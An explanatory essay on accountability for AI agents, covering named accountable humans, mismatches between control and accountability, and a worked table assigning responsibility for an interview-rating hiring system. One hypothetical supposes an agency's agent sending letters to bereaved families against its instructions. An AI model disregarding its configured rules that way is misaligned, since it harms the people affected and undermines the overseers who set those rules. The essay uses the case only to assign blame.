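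### Naming a human for an AI agent

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out many steps with little supervision. A survey cited by BCG (2025), the consultancy, found that 10 per cent of companies let agents make decisions and that 35 per cent were likely to within three years. Renieris, Kiron, Mills and Kleppe gave advice on governing agents in a September 2026 article by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG. SmarterArticles reports that about 21 of the 29 experts who responded from the article's panel agreed that governance "that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail", and five disagreed. Simon Chesterman, a law professor, described the danger as "the model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged".

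The article advises companies to "name a human accountable for every decision", because courts and regulators will want someone to hold responsible. It also advises them to "govern the system, not the agent", which means covering the developers, the deployer and the people who decided what the agent would be used for. SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two recommendations, since naming someone is much easier than governing a system well.

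The two pieces of advice are compatible when the named person controls the system. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She can fairly be held accountable for the agent without approving each message, because she sets and revises its rules, such as never sharing unpublished work.

Control and accountability are mismatched when an organization holds someone accountable for a system she cannot control. Suppose a benefits agency's AI agent sends 1,200 letters a day, and the agency names a clerk as accountable for all of them. Reading each for 30 seconds would take her ten hours. She did not write the agent's rules and cannot change them. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) draws on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to argue that control breaks down when a system acts faster than its observer can respond. The clerk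 is therefore in a moral crumple zone from her first day. People may also be quick to blame her. *When Agent Accountability Lands on Managers* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants in which people attributed more responsibility to a human decision-maker when that person was paired with AI.

Before naming someone as accountable for an agent, a company can ask whether she has the power and the time to stop it, change what it may do and read its logs. If she does not, the company should name someone more senior or divide the role. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* recommends dividing it, with the people who build, train and tune agents accountable for accuracy and safeguards. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which points to a different person. If nobody told the agency's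 agent to hold back letters to bereaved families, the official who wrote its rules should answer for the failure. If the rules included that instruction and the agent sent the letters anyway, whoever configured or supplied the agent should be questioned first.

A single named contact is still useful to the family, who should not have to work out the agency's structure before they can complain. Her duty would be to find out what happened and give them an answer.

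### A worked allocation for a hiring system

Gaube and colleagues describe a system that transcribes applicants' recorded video interviews and rates their fit from 0 to 100. The developers trained it on 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor sound causes transcription errors, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English, and can lower their ratings. A hiring manager decides whom to invite and may ignore the rating. A technician watches for patterns across groups, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is unfair.

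In their description, the hiring manager has to check the system and also finish the hiring quickly. The technician and the compliance officer can both stop the system, so each may wait for the other. The allocation below is one way to avoid both problems, for an employer that has 600 applicants and invites those who score 60 or more.

| Decision part | Who controls it | Who answers for it | Record that proves it |
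|---|---|---|---|
| What the rating measures and the data behind it | Vendor | Vendor, to the employer | Description of the training data; test results by accent and sound quality |
| Choice of this system | HR director | HR director, to the board | Signed justification, including a trial of the human review |
| Model version | Vendor | Vendor, to the employer | Notice of each change; version stored with every rating |
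| Threshold of 60 | HR director | HR director, to the compliance officer | Old and new values, date, reason and expected effect by group |
| Time and targets for reviewers | HR director | HR director, to the board and staff representatives | Staffing plan, targets and total hours |
| Inviting or rejecting one applicant | Hiring manager, within the time she has | Hiring manager, to the HR director | What the screen showed, any first judgement and her reason |
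| Reply to an error report | Technician; vendor for faults in the model | Technician, to the HR director; vendor, under the contract | Report, reply and both dates |
| Stopping the system | Technician; compliance officer if he fails to act within a week | Whichever of them had the duty at the time | Warning, date and decision |

The hiring manager can answer for individual applicants only if reviewing their interviews is feasible. At ten minutes each, watching all 600 would take 100 hours. If a warning tool flags 60 with poor transcripts, watching those takes 10 hours, and watching a random 30 of the rest before seeing their ratings takes another five. The HR director therefore has to give the manager at least 15 hours, plus time to make the decisions. The random sample also helps the technician find errors that the warning tool misses.

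An accountant from Brazil records her interview on a cheap microphone. The transcript garbles her answers, she scores 41, and the employer rejects her. If the screen showed a warning and the hiring manager had time to watch the recording but did not, the hiring manager is accountable for the rejection. If the HR director had cut the 15 hours to five, the staffing plan is evidence that he is responsible. If the warning tool showed nothing, the hiring manager had no particular reason to doubt the rating, and the vendor has to explain its tests. If other hiring managers had reported the same fault two months earlier, the dates show whether the technician failed to pass the reports on or the vendor failed to reply.

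A vendor may refuse to give a small employer version records or to accept a deadline for replies. The HR director then cannot fill in those rows, and the only control he has left is deciding whether to buy the system. If he buys it anyway, he is responsible for using ratings that nobody at the company can trace, and he should not pass that responsibility on to the hiring manager.
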